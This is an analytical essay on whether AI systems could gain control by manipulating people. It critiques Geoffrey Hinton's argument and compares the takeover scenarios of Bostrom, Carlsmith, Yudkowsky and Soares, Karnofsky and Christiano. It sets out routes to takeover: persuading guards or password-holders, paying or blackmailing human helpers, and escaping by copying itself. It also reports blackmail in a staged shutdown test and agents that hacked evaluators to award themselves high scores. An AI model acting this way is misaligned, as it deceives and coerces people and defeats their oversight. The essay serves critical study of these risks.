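# Manipulation of humans as a route to AI control

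## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI system is software with no body, running on computers that people own, maintain and can switch off. Anyone who claims that such a system could take control from humans therefore has to explain how. One answer, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has pressed since 2023, is that the system would get people to act for it. A program that can hold a conversation can ask people to do things, and those people have hands, passwords, bank accounts and sometimes a say in what the program may do next. If the system could reliably get people to do what it asked, including those who can switch it off, its lack of a body would matter much less.

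The idea that talk can be power is old. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, counts manipulation as a form of power because it gets a person to do something that they were not at first inclined to do. A confidence trickster, for example, does this without force. People dispute whether software could manipulate enough people, or the right few, for long enough that nobody could undo the result.

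### Where manipulation fits in the argument

The outcome at issue is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that this can happen passively, when people cede control bit by bit, or actively, when AI systems undermine control in pursuit of goals of their own. The worry about manipulation mostly concerns the active kind, and the argument behind it is a chain:

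1. A capable AI system has goals that conflict with ours.
2. It seeks control as a subgoal, that is, as something that helps it reach its other goals.
3. It finds a means of gaining control.
4. People cannot reverse the result.

Conflicting goals can arise without malice. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn a goal that is close to the intended one but later leads to different behaviour. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but harmless, whereas the chain concerns systems capable enough for the mismatch to matter.

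The step from conflicting goals to seeking control rests on an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain roughly that an agent will usually get further with any goal if it gains more resources, stays in operation and keeps others from interfering, so an agent that pursues its goals persistently enough will tend to do all three. For example, a system that runs a warehouse can't keep the warehouse tidy once somebody has switched the system off. An agent doesn't need ambition or a dislike of people to behave this way.

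Manipulation is only a possible means of gaining control. The possibility of manipulation doesn't show that a system would have conflicting goals or would seek control, and researchers disagree sharply about both. This section assumes both, since the question of means wouldn't otherwise arise. A system might also gain control by breaking into computers, or people might give it authority because it does the work well.

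People may be able to reverse the result of a manipulation. An engineer whom a system persuades to leave it running overnight can still switch it off in the morning. Uuk and colleagues describe a grading by Stix and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes deviation, which does little harm and is easy to stop, from bounded loss of control, which does great harm but which people can still interrupt, and strict loss of control, which does great harm and is very hard to interrupt. A single successful deception would usually belong at the low end. To support the argument, manipulation would have to keep working on people who have had time to notice it, or win the system something that it keeps after they notice.

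The *International AI Safety Report* divides the matter differently, into capability, propensity and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The last of these sets manipulation apart from the other routes. A customer service chatbot has no way to copy itself to a new data centre, but it does talk to people all day, and talking to people is the access that manipulation calls for. (Whether it talks to the *right* people is less clear. Few of those who complain about a late parcel can change what an AI company's systems are allowed to do.)

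### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, threats and payment

Writers on this subject use "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. To see the difference, suppose a man wants the night caretaker of an office building to let him in.

Persuasion, in the wide sense, is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. In the fair version, the man explains that he left his laptop upstairs, shows his staff pass, and waits while the caretaker checks it. Philosophers call this rational persuasion, which offers reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also use the word for both fair and unfair influence, though they note that some authors reserve it for the fair kind. Software can also persuade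 people without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish for it to convince him of that.

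Manipulation gets round a person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. For example, a man without a pass tells a caretaker that any decent person would let him in out of the rain, and keeps at it until the caretaker feels too guilty to ask for one. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the proposed definitions into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The *International AI Safety Report*, which refers to influence without a person's "full awareness or understanding", leans towards treating manipulation as hidden influence. The encyclopedia's objection to that view seems right: people who are being guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants and give in anyway. This report follows Joel Rudinow's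 1978 definition, which covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. The encyclopedia points out that this definition doesn't explain what the two have in common, but the gap matters little for a question about control, because the caretaker opens the door whether deceived or made to feel guilty.

Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. Here the man says he works in the building but never has. Manipulation does not require deception, since the guilt trip may contain no falsehood. Deception is harder to define when the deceiver is software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) reports broad agreement that deception involves intending someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. The *International AI Safety Report* instead defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and makes no assumption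 about whether AI systems have experiences. The second definition is easier to apply because an observer can check what a system wrote and whether it was true much more easily than what the system intended.

If the man instead threatens to report the caretaker for sleeping on duty unless the door opens, he is using coercion, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation perverts the way the person decides. The threatened caretaker may be thinking perfectly clearly, because the threat has made opening the door the less bad option.

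Payment also changes the options, by rewarding the caretaker for agreeing. The man offers fifty pounds, and the caretaker takes it. The caretaker's beliefs don't have to change, and he may think the whole thing is a bad idea. Software that can act as well as talk could use either payment or blackmail. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI agents, meaning systems that can buy things and deal with third parties, could order presents for the people they target, or blackmail them.

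Security specialists call much of this social engineering, which means tricking or pressing a person into granting access or approval. A typical victim is a caretaker who opens the door to someone posing as an employee. Real attempts also mix the methods. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body.

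### What skill at argument leaves open

These distinctions matter because there is little reason to think that a system that can do one of these things can do them all. To argue well, a system needs relevant facts, fluent language and a listener who is willing to hear it out. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents that influence one another, names two further skills needed for deception: spotting what the target cannot check independently, and keeping a false story consistent. Both seem at least as necessary for deceiving people, who can check a claim with a colleague.

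To coerce someone, an AI system needs leverage, such as a secret to expose or access to something the person values, and to bribe someone it needs money. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, an early chatbot sent one user a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", but a system cannot carry out such a threat with words alone. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues judged that coercion by AI remained largely hypothetical, while persuasion by AI had already been documented.

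Evidence that AI argues well is not by itself evidence that it can deceive or coerce. Uuk and colleagues assess persuasion and strategic deception as separate properties and rate both "weakly plausible", but on different grounds. Seven assessments of studies support the rating for deception, while persuasion is among the properties for which they found few studies, narrow experiments, or both. They use this rating to grade the evidence, not to estimate probability.

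The inference also fails in the other direction. A system that barely shifts anyone's view on tax policy might still be very good at impersonating the head of the IT department. The target only has to believe for a minute or two that they are talking to someone with the right to make the request, which doesn't require changing their mind about anything they care about.

### How researchers measure persuasion

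Most of the experimental evidence concerns attitude change, the shift in a person's stated agreement with a claim after a message or a conversation. Suppose a researcher asks two thousand people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should close its centre to cars, and randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group talks for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the closure. The control group talks with the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then answers the question again.

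Suppose that the first group's average rises from 50 to 58, and the control group's from 50 to 51. Perhaps answering the question once made a few people reconsider. Whatever the cause, the chatbot's arguments had no part in that single point, so the researcher takes it away:

(58 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 7 points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, define the effect slightly differently, as the gap between the two groups' averages after the conversation. That gives 58 − 51, also 7, but only because both groups started at the same average. If the control group had started at 52 and finished at 53, the first method would still give 7, but the second would give 5. Random assignment makes such starting differences small when the groups are large.

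The measured effect of a chatbot depends as much on what the control group does as on how the effect is calculated. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the control group information cards that also favoured one side, so their figures show what the chatbot adds to the effect of the cards. This is a more demanding comparison than one with a control group that chats about cooking. They also report odds ratios instead of differences in percentage points. If 30 people in 100 sign a petition after talking to a chatbot and 20 in 100 sign without it, the odds are 30 to 70 against 20 to 80, and the ratio is about 1.7. The same result sounds rather different when reported as a difference of 10 percentage points.

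An average effect of 7 points could mean that everybody moved by 7, or that a fifth of the group moved by 35 while the rest stayed put. The two might have much the same effect on an election, but the difference would matter for a system that needs to persuade only one person with the right password.

The figure also doesn't show that the change lasts. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. At that rate, the invented 7 points would shrink to between 2.5 and 3. That is still a durable change from one short conversation, and a system that talks to someone every day could try to persuade them repeatedly.

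Stated agreement is also an imperfect guide to belief. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety, says that people sometimes profess beliefs to signal which group they belong to, and that such beliefs are easy to change and have little effect on what people do. The essay proposes a much harder test, in which a person is warned that an AI system may lie to them and can fake its sources, then talks to it for as long as they like. The system succeeds if the person trusts it above their other sources of information for the next few days. Highly competent persuasion would succeed about half the time on this test, a standard that can't be converted into points on a 0 to 100 scale.

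Some researchers now directly measure whether persuasion leads people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted a petition as signed only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. They found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. Attitude scores therefore cannot be used to predict behaviour, even when the behaviour is as easy as signing a petition, and giving an AI system access to something important has higher stakes.

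People who accept that a misaligned system might seek control disagree about how much control it could gain through persuasion. Hinton thinks a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could take control by persuasion alone. Others think a system would combine manipulation with hacking and whatever authority people had already given it. Sceptics think persuasion is too weak to give anyone control, however clever the persuader.

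## Hinton's argument that persuasion would be enough

Geoffrey Hinton spent about fifty years working on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. The work earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Within two days he told two audiences that a machine cleverer than us could get its way by manipulating us.

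### What he has said since 2023

On 2 May a CNN interviewer asked Hinton how AI could kill people. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a set of transcribed extracts on the online forum LessWrong, includes his answer. He said that a system much smarter than us would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from us, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He added that the system would program its way round the restrictions we put on it as well as manipulate people into doing what it wants, so even this first version of his argument did not rely on persuasion alone.

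The next day he spoke by video to a conference held by *MIT Technology Review*. When the interviewer mentioned closing the laptop whenever a chatbot felt uncanny, Hinton replied that these systems would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from everything by Machiavelli, the Renaissance writer on how rulers get and keep power. He compared people facing such systems to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise that they could have neither. Machines that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers", he said, and somebody who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, also records Hinton's argument that sooner or later someone will let these systems set their own subgoals, and that they will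 quickly find that control helps with almost any goal.

On the day of that talk, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on Twitter that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was baloney. Two days later Hinton asked him what his plan was for making sure that something much smarter than us doesn't "manipulate us into giving it control".

He applied the argument to the off switch in an interview with *60 Minutes* that October. The interviewer asked what he would say to someone who argued that we could just turn malevolent systems off. He answered that they would be able to manipulate people, and again mentioned the novels and Machiavelli (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). Earlier in the interview he had said they might also escape control by writing code to modify themselves. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI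 will learn to 'manipulate people'*, reported the answer under a headline in which Hinton predicts that rogue AI will learn to do this to avoid being switched off. In the transcript he says only that the systems will be *able* to manipulate people, and when asked about a takeover he says, "I'm not saying it will happen."

His most sweeping statement is a remark to CNBC, which Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, a critical newsletter essay from the autumn of 2025, quotes with two cuts. An AI more intelligent than us would become much better than any person at persuading us, Hinton said, and if it were not in control, "all that has to be done is to persuade". Donald Trump, in his example, didn't invade the Capitol but persuaded people to do it. At some point the issue would become less about finding a kill switch than about the powers of persuasion. (Because of the cuts, it is hard to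 tell how closely he tied the Capitol to the switch.)

In August 2025, Hinton spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that he warned AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. In another interview, described in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he said the systems would also be smarter than us emotionally, and so better at manipulating people's emotions.

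His emphasis shifted in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Egan's *Godfather of AI* reports that at the next Ai4, in August, Hinton expected "lots of nasty cyberattacks" and doubted that we could keep control simply by outthinking the machines. He told the *Guardian* that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might come by the end of 2027. Mediafax's account of that interview, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, gives his examples as an attack on the electricity supply and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports that he spoke to Britain's Channel 4 News about new viruses and access to the systems that control nuclear weapons. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he compared human oversight of a far more intelligent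 system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". According to Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), the example of an AI deceiving people at that event came from the other speaker, the researcher Paul Christiano.

These accounts barely mention persuasion. There are no reports that Hinton has withdrawn the claim, and journalists may have left it out. But someone who knew his views only from coverage in the autumn of 2026 would probably think he was worried about hacking.

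### The argument step by step

Hinton usually makes the argument in two or three sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. AI systems learn how to manipulate people from what people have written.
2. A system much more intelligent than people would be better at manipulation than any person.
3. Anyone who can talk to people, and does it skilfully enough, can get them to act.
4. An off switch is no safeguard if the system can persuade the person in charge of it not to use it.

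Hinton concludes that a system much more intelligent than people could gain control by talking, if it sought control. Around the time he left Google, he asked in an interview whether AI systems would have goals of their own and want to manipulate people to achieve them, or whether people would somehow be able to control the systems (quoted in KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*).

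The third premise is obviously true if it means only that talk can get some people to do some things, such as deliver a pizza ordered by phone. But Hinton's conclusion requires the stronger claim that the system can get particular people to do things they have good reason not to do, and that their employer may have forbidden. An engineer who would restart a server on request may still refuse to give the system a password.

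The fourth premise is about one person and one switch. An AI company would normally have several people who could shut a system down, and this changes the odds in a way that depends on what the system is after. Suppose that there are five engineers, that any of them can switch it off, and that all five have become suspicious. To stay on, the system has to talk every one of them round. If it has an 80% chance with each, and the chances are independent, it succeeds with all five about a third of the time:

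0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose the system needs only a password, which any of the five engineers could give it. A much weaker persuader could succeed at this. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each engineer, the chance that all five refuse is again 0.8 to the fifth power, so it gets the password about two thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, and real engineers aren't independent, since one might warn the others or the same lie might fool them all. Still, persuading someone to let the system out appears to be considerably easier than persuading people to keep it running. A system trying to keep running is in the position of the defender in a cyberattack, who, as Hinton pointed out at Ai4 in 2026, must succeed every time, while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

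This supports Hinton's argument in one way, because the five engineers would no longer matter to a system that had used the password to copy itself to a computer elsewhere. But its escape would also have depended on copying software and finding somewhere to run it, so persuasion alone wouldn't have been enough.

### Where the skill would come from

Hinton expects AI systems to be very good at manipulation because they have read what we wrote and because they will be more intelligent than we are. He tends not to distinguish between these two reasons.

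The first reason concerns how developers train language models. A model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts it to improve its predictions. The texts include sales patter, love letters, fraudulent emails and speeches to juries, and a model that predicts them well can also write them. In an interview quoted by TechRadar, Hinton said that AI learned its manipulative skills "just from trying to predict the next word", because people do a lot of manipulation. This is plausible, and it explains how a system could have the skill without anyone intending it.

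But such a model learns to predict what a person would write next. If it predicted perfectly, it would write as people do and manipulate about as well as they do. The best human manipulators are alarming, but we have lived with them for a long time and they have not taken over the world by talking. Novels and Machiavelli are also odd choices as Hinton's examples of what a model could learn manipulation from. In a novel, the victim believes the lie because the author wrote the story that way. Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* after the Medici family had removed him from office, and he did not get his old job back even though he dedicated the book to one of them.

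Imitation might make a system somewhat more persuasive than the people it imitates. A model could combine a swindler's patter with a doctor's knowledge of medicine and a native speaker's command of forty languages. It also learns how people tend to reply, because it is trained to predict both sides of a conversation, and this is useful for persuasion. To choose the message that will get a desired reply, however, a system also has to compare possible messages by their likely results, or developers have to train it in a way that rewards the messages that work.

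A system can learn to deceive through reward, without any human text. The Conversation, in a 2023 article that takes up Hinton's CNN interview, lists systems that learned to bluff at poker and to feint in the computer game StarCraft II. The strongest poker programs learned mostly by playing against copies of themselves, and they bluffed because bluffing won. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives chatbots a different kind of reward, based on people's ratings of their answers. At the Hinton Lectures, Hinton objected that a system which produces answers humans like isn't necessarily pursuing the goals we intended. His objection was about goals, but this training may also affect skill, since a model rewarded for human approval gets a lot of practice at winning it. It is uncertain how far that practice would help the model get a password out of a wary engineer, because the people rating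 its answers usually have no reason to resist it.

A second possible advantage is scale. At MIT Hinton compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen a hundred million and would notice trends that the first never could. He also described ten thousand copies of one model, each learning from different data and sharing what it learned with all the others. He was explaining why digital systems learn better than brains and didn't apply either example to manipulation, but both would fit. A system that had talked to a hundred million people might well find ways of influencing them that no human has noticed. But unlike the doctor, who finds out whether patients recover, a chatbot that urges someone to see a dentist seldom learns whether they went. Without that information, its conversations show mostly what people *say* in reply. A company that could connect its conversations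 to purchases, donations or sign-ups would have much better training data.

Hinton seems to think that an AI system's intelligence will carry over to persuasion, and he has said that if you had a debate with one of these systems about anything, you'd lose. But people who lose debates often keep their opinions. Intelligence should help a persuader when something would move the listener and the difficulty is finding it. Chess programs overtook the world champion because there were better moves to find than the ones he was playing. Hinton assumes in his second premise that there are likewise sentences no human has thought of that would get a careful engineer to hand over a password, but whether they exist depends on engineers as much as on machines.

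Hinton does sometimes appeal to evidence. In the interview that TechRadar reported, he said that studies more than a year old had found AI as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better if both could see that person's Facebook page. He didn't name the studies, but the closest match is a debate experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues released in 2024 and published the following year as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. If he meant that one, he had the pattern about right. GPT-4 did roughly as well as human debaters when neither had personal information about the opponent, and better when it had some. But that information was a few facts participants had supplied themselves, such as age, education and political affiliation, not a Facebook page. The experiment also measured how far people's agreement shifted in an open debate, so calling it manipulation makes the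 result sound more sinister than it was. And it compared GPT-4 only with ordinary people in short online debates, which is far from showing that AI is better than *any* person at getting people to act.

Hinton also cites blackmail as evidence. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he argued against his fellow AI pioneer Yann LeCun that language models were already trying to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown. This happened in a staged test with a fictional engineer. The test may show something about what a system would be willing to do, but blackmail works by threat, so it doesn't show that the system is persuasive.

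### Children, candy and the Capitol

Hinton's case draws much of its force from comparisons. The best is the parent who offers a two-year-old peas or cauliflower, because it describes a real technique. It works because the child doesn't know that refusing both is possible. An engineer in charge of an off switch does know that she can switch the system off. Unlike a toddler, she also has colleagues to ask, written procedures, a record of what the system told her last week, and experience of being lied to. Even with toddlers the technique has limits. The more intelligent party doesn't always win, and adults who do win often do it by picking the child up rather than by persuasion.

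The candy example is a weaker comparison because candy is payment, and it works on the child only as long as the adult controls the supply. The example of a five-year-old supervising a tough adult also isn't about persuasion, because toughness has nothing to do with talk. In all three cases the adult is cleverer than the child but also stronger, richer and legally in charge, so it's hard to say how much of the adult's control comes from intelligence.

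Children usually learn quite soon to see through the choice between peas and cauliflower. Cybernetic Forests argues that adults can likewise learn to resist chatbots if they stop treating fluent text as a sign of thought. The essay accepts that these systems will steer people, but blames the companies that design them. That complaint concerns people using AI on other people and doesn't address what a misaligned system might do. The point about learned resistance answers Hinton more directly. He might reply that children catch up because their parents stay roughly as clever as before, whereas AI systems keep improving.

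The Capitol attack is the only one of Hinton's examples in which persuasion among adults leads to an attempt to seize power. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the building while Congress was confirming that he had lost the presidential election. Trump denies having incited them. Even if Hinton is right that Trump persuaded them, he was the sitting president, speaking to people who had followed him for years and had come to Washington because they already believed him. A stranger could not have persuaded them with the same words. The attempt also failed. The police cleared the building, and Congress finished confirming the result that night.

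The example shows, as Hinton intends, that a speaker can bring about physical action without being there. It also suggests that a persuader might need only a few thousand committed people rather than a majority. But it can't show that skill with words is enough, because Trump also had an office, a party and years of television behind him. An AI system would have to acquire something similar before it could have the same influence. That is conceivable, since many millions of people already talk to chatbots and some of them trust the answers a great deal, but such a following takes time to build, and people would be able to see it growing.

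All these comparisons rest on the general claim that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. This claim is hard to assess, partly because it depends on what counts as control. Heads of government routinely give orders to scientists who are cleverer than they are. Hinton could answer that differences in intelligence between humans are tiny compared with the one he has in mind, and he may be right. But then we can't learn much about the case that worries him from the examples of control we have, which all involve humans or other animals.

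### The best reply on his behalf

A defender of Hinton can give up most of the comparisons and keep the one about the child and the peas. The child loses that exchange because the parent decides which options to mention, and adults are in the same position whenever someone who knows more describes the options to them. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in the software that monitors an AI system and asks the system for possible repairs. It offers two that work, but both leave a gap that the system could use later. She picks the better one, tests it, and shows it to her colleagues. Everything the system told her about the two repairs was accurate, and it didn't charm her or wear her down. Her experience and her colleagues protect her only if one of them sees the gap or thinks of a third repair. As people leave more technical work to AI systems, cases like this will probably become easier to arrange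 and harder to check.

This seems to me the strongest form of the argument, and it differs from the one Hinton usually gives.

Hinton's argument relies on the system knowing more than the people it advises, so the argument would hold even if no sentence could persuade a careful engineer to hand over a password.

A defender can also point out that Hinton is mostly asking what we should count on. He asked Domingos what the plan is, and he has often said how uncertain he is. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes him comparing the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board, and adding that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance". By this reasoning, he only has to show that persuasion might succeed. His usual estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity covers every means, so we can't tell from it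 how much weight he gives to persuasion.

On this reading, Hinton's answer to *60 Minutes* is sound. If a capable system can talk to the people who guard the switch, it would be unwise to treat the switch as a complete safeguard. But his CNBC remark that all a system has to do is persuade implies that persuasion would work on people who have been warned, can talk to one another, and want to stay in charge. Neither the comparisons nor the studies come close to establishing that.

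### Why he wants AI to care about people

Hinton's proposed remedy follows from his doubts about restraint. If a system can talk its way past any restriction that people enforce, better restrictions won't help for long, and safety depends on whether the system tries to get past them. At Ai4 in 2025 he said that the technology companies' plan to keep humans dominant over submissive machines was "not going to work", because the machines would find ways round it. He suggested building "maternal instincts" into them instead, saying that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

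Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do this. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that in a 2026 talk he called it "the best I can do here, so far". News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that in Vienna that October, he said he wants developers to choose training texts carefully, so that a model learns what good behaviour is before it is trained on examples of bad behaviour. Developers currently train models on everything and correct the result afterwards with human feedback, which he compared to putting a nice coat of paint on a rusty car. Under his approach, a model would still read Machiavelli, but only once it could recognise the manipulation he recommends.

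A system able to rewrite itself might remove its maternal instinct. Hinton thinks most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die. He told the audience in 2026 that we would have to rely on the caring systems to protect us from any that went rogue. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and an old friend of his, thinks the framing is wrong. Egan quotes her reply that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and that AI should preserve human agency.

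Li's objection touches on how little control a baby has over its mother, which the comparison with mothers obscures. She gets up when it cries, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and a few years later she will steer it by asking whether it wants the peas or the cauliflower. A system that cared about us might manipulate us all the time, for what it believed to be our own good. Hinton's proposal is meant to keep people alive and well under something more intelligent than they are, but it would do little to keep them in charge.

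## Authors who treat manipulation as one means among several

In most detailed accounts of how an AI system might gain control, manipulation is one of several means. The system also hacks, earns money, invents things or takes over work that people would rather not do, and it uses manipulation for what it can't achieve in these other ways. Authors disagree about how much it would need manipulation for, and how good at it the system would have to be.

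Some accounts assume a system with extraordinary skill, able to talk a careful person into something no human could. Others require only ordinary skill, roughly that of a competent salesman or swindler, which the system uses on a great many people or on people who already partly share its goals. An engineer who has resisted every human con artist would give way only to a system with extraordinary skill, and one with ordinary skill would target someone else.

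### Superhuman skill as one of several powers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six tasks at which a machine might greatly outdo people: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls a sufficient advantage at any of them a superpower. A system could use manipulation to win human supporters, influence governments and organisations, or persuade its guards to let it out of a "box", a computer with no connection to the outside world.

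Bostrom considers self-improvement the most important superpower, because a system that can make itself more intelligent can then acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, the system improves itself, prepares in secret and finally acts in the open. During the secret stage, it either persuades its guards to give it an internet connection or hacks its way out. Bostrom accepts that it might then gain power by hijacking politics and biasing what people hear, but he thinks this could be needlessly slow for a machine that can build its own technology.

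Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion. A system could meet this definition through science and hacking alone, without any skill at persuasion.

The report multiplies six probabilities. Carlsmith gives 65% to such systems becoming feasible by 2070, and 80% to people having strong incentives to build them. He gives 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use, and 65% to some of the misaligned ones seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The chance that this grows until practically all of humanity has lost power is 40%, and the chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe is 95%. Each figure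 assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Manipulation bears mainly on his fifth figure, the 40% for power-seeking that grows until people can't stop it, but that figure covers every other means too. Someone who thinks persuasion is weak should lower it, but can't tell from Carlsmith's report by how much.

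Of the writers in this group, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume an AI with the most skill at manipulation, though their argument probably depends on that skill the least. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, which Soares defines in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, as AI that outdoes the best human at every mental task, including persuasion. The two decline to predict how a superintelligence would win, and compare the problem to chess, where a novice can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing which moves it will play.

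They tell an illustrative story about an invented AI called Sable. It copies itself out of its developer's computers, gets hold of money and has people do physical work for it. Later it releases an engineered virus, and people come to depend on AI to treat the sick and replace lost workers. Sable gets people to help it by the usual means, such as pay, lies and threats, and it rarely needs to say anything that no human could have thought of.

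### Ordinary skill on a large scale

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between technical skill and persuasion in a 2008 essay, using an example that Bostrom retells. A superintelligence works out how to build tiny machines from proteins, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then needs someone to receive the vials and mix the contents, who can be anyone with an internet connection whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. The plan requires biochemistry far beyond human ability but no more than human skill at persuasion, since people carry packages for strangers every day.

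Suppose that one person in a thousand would agree to mix the vials. If the system approaches *N* people and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*.

That comes to about 63% for a thousand people and more than 99% for five thousand, even though the system has become no better at persuading any one person.

Using ordinary persuasive skill on a large number of people makes the attempt harder to keep secret. If one person in a thousand agrees to help, and one in a hundred of those who refuse reports the request, a system that approaches five thousand people can expect about five helpers and fifty reports. Swindlers can tolerate that ratio because the police seldom trace them and nobody can switch them off. A system that still runs on its developer's computers is in a much worse position. The method therefore suits a system that already has copies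 elsewhere, or one whose requests look too innocent to report. It also doesn't help a system that needs a password known to only five people.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked, bases his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) on how many AI systems there could be. He describes Bostrom's superpowers, then argues that much of the danger would remain without them, even if AI systems were only about as capable as people. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could then earn money to buy more computers and run more copies.

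He expects these copies to recruit human allies. They could manipulate, deceive or threaten people, but they could also honestly promise to treat their helpers well if AI ends up in charge. The allies could buy or rent property where the copies could build up robots and other equipment, safe from interference. Manipulation is useful in this account because the copies can't do physical work themselves at first, and they would need it less once they had robots.

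The argument assumes that the copies would work together against people, which is a claim about their goals, and that they would do so before anyone stopped them. If they did work together, their individual skill would matter much less. A human organisation that wanted to try a hundred thousand different approaches to a hundred thousand officials would have to recruit, pay and trust a hundred thousand persuaders. By Karnofsky's estimate, a system could assign that many copies to the task and still have more than 99.9% of them free for other work.

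### Christiano's account of a takeover

Paul Christiano combines many of these elements in his three Hinton Lectures of November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. In the transcript published by Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals are in charge, as humans are today. Donald Trump would then be as ineffective at stopping them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

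He starts from the July break-in at Hugging Face. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI's agents found cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, and worked out that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was testing them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal system and were awarding themselves high scores.

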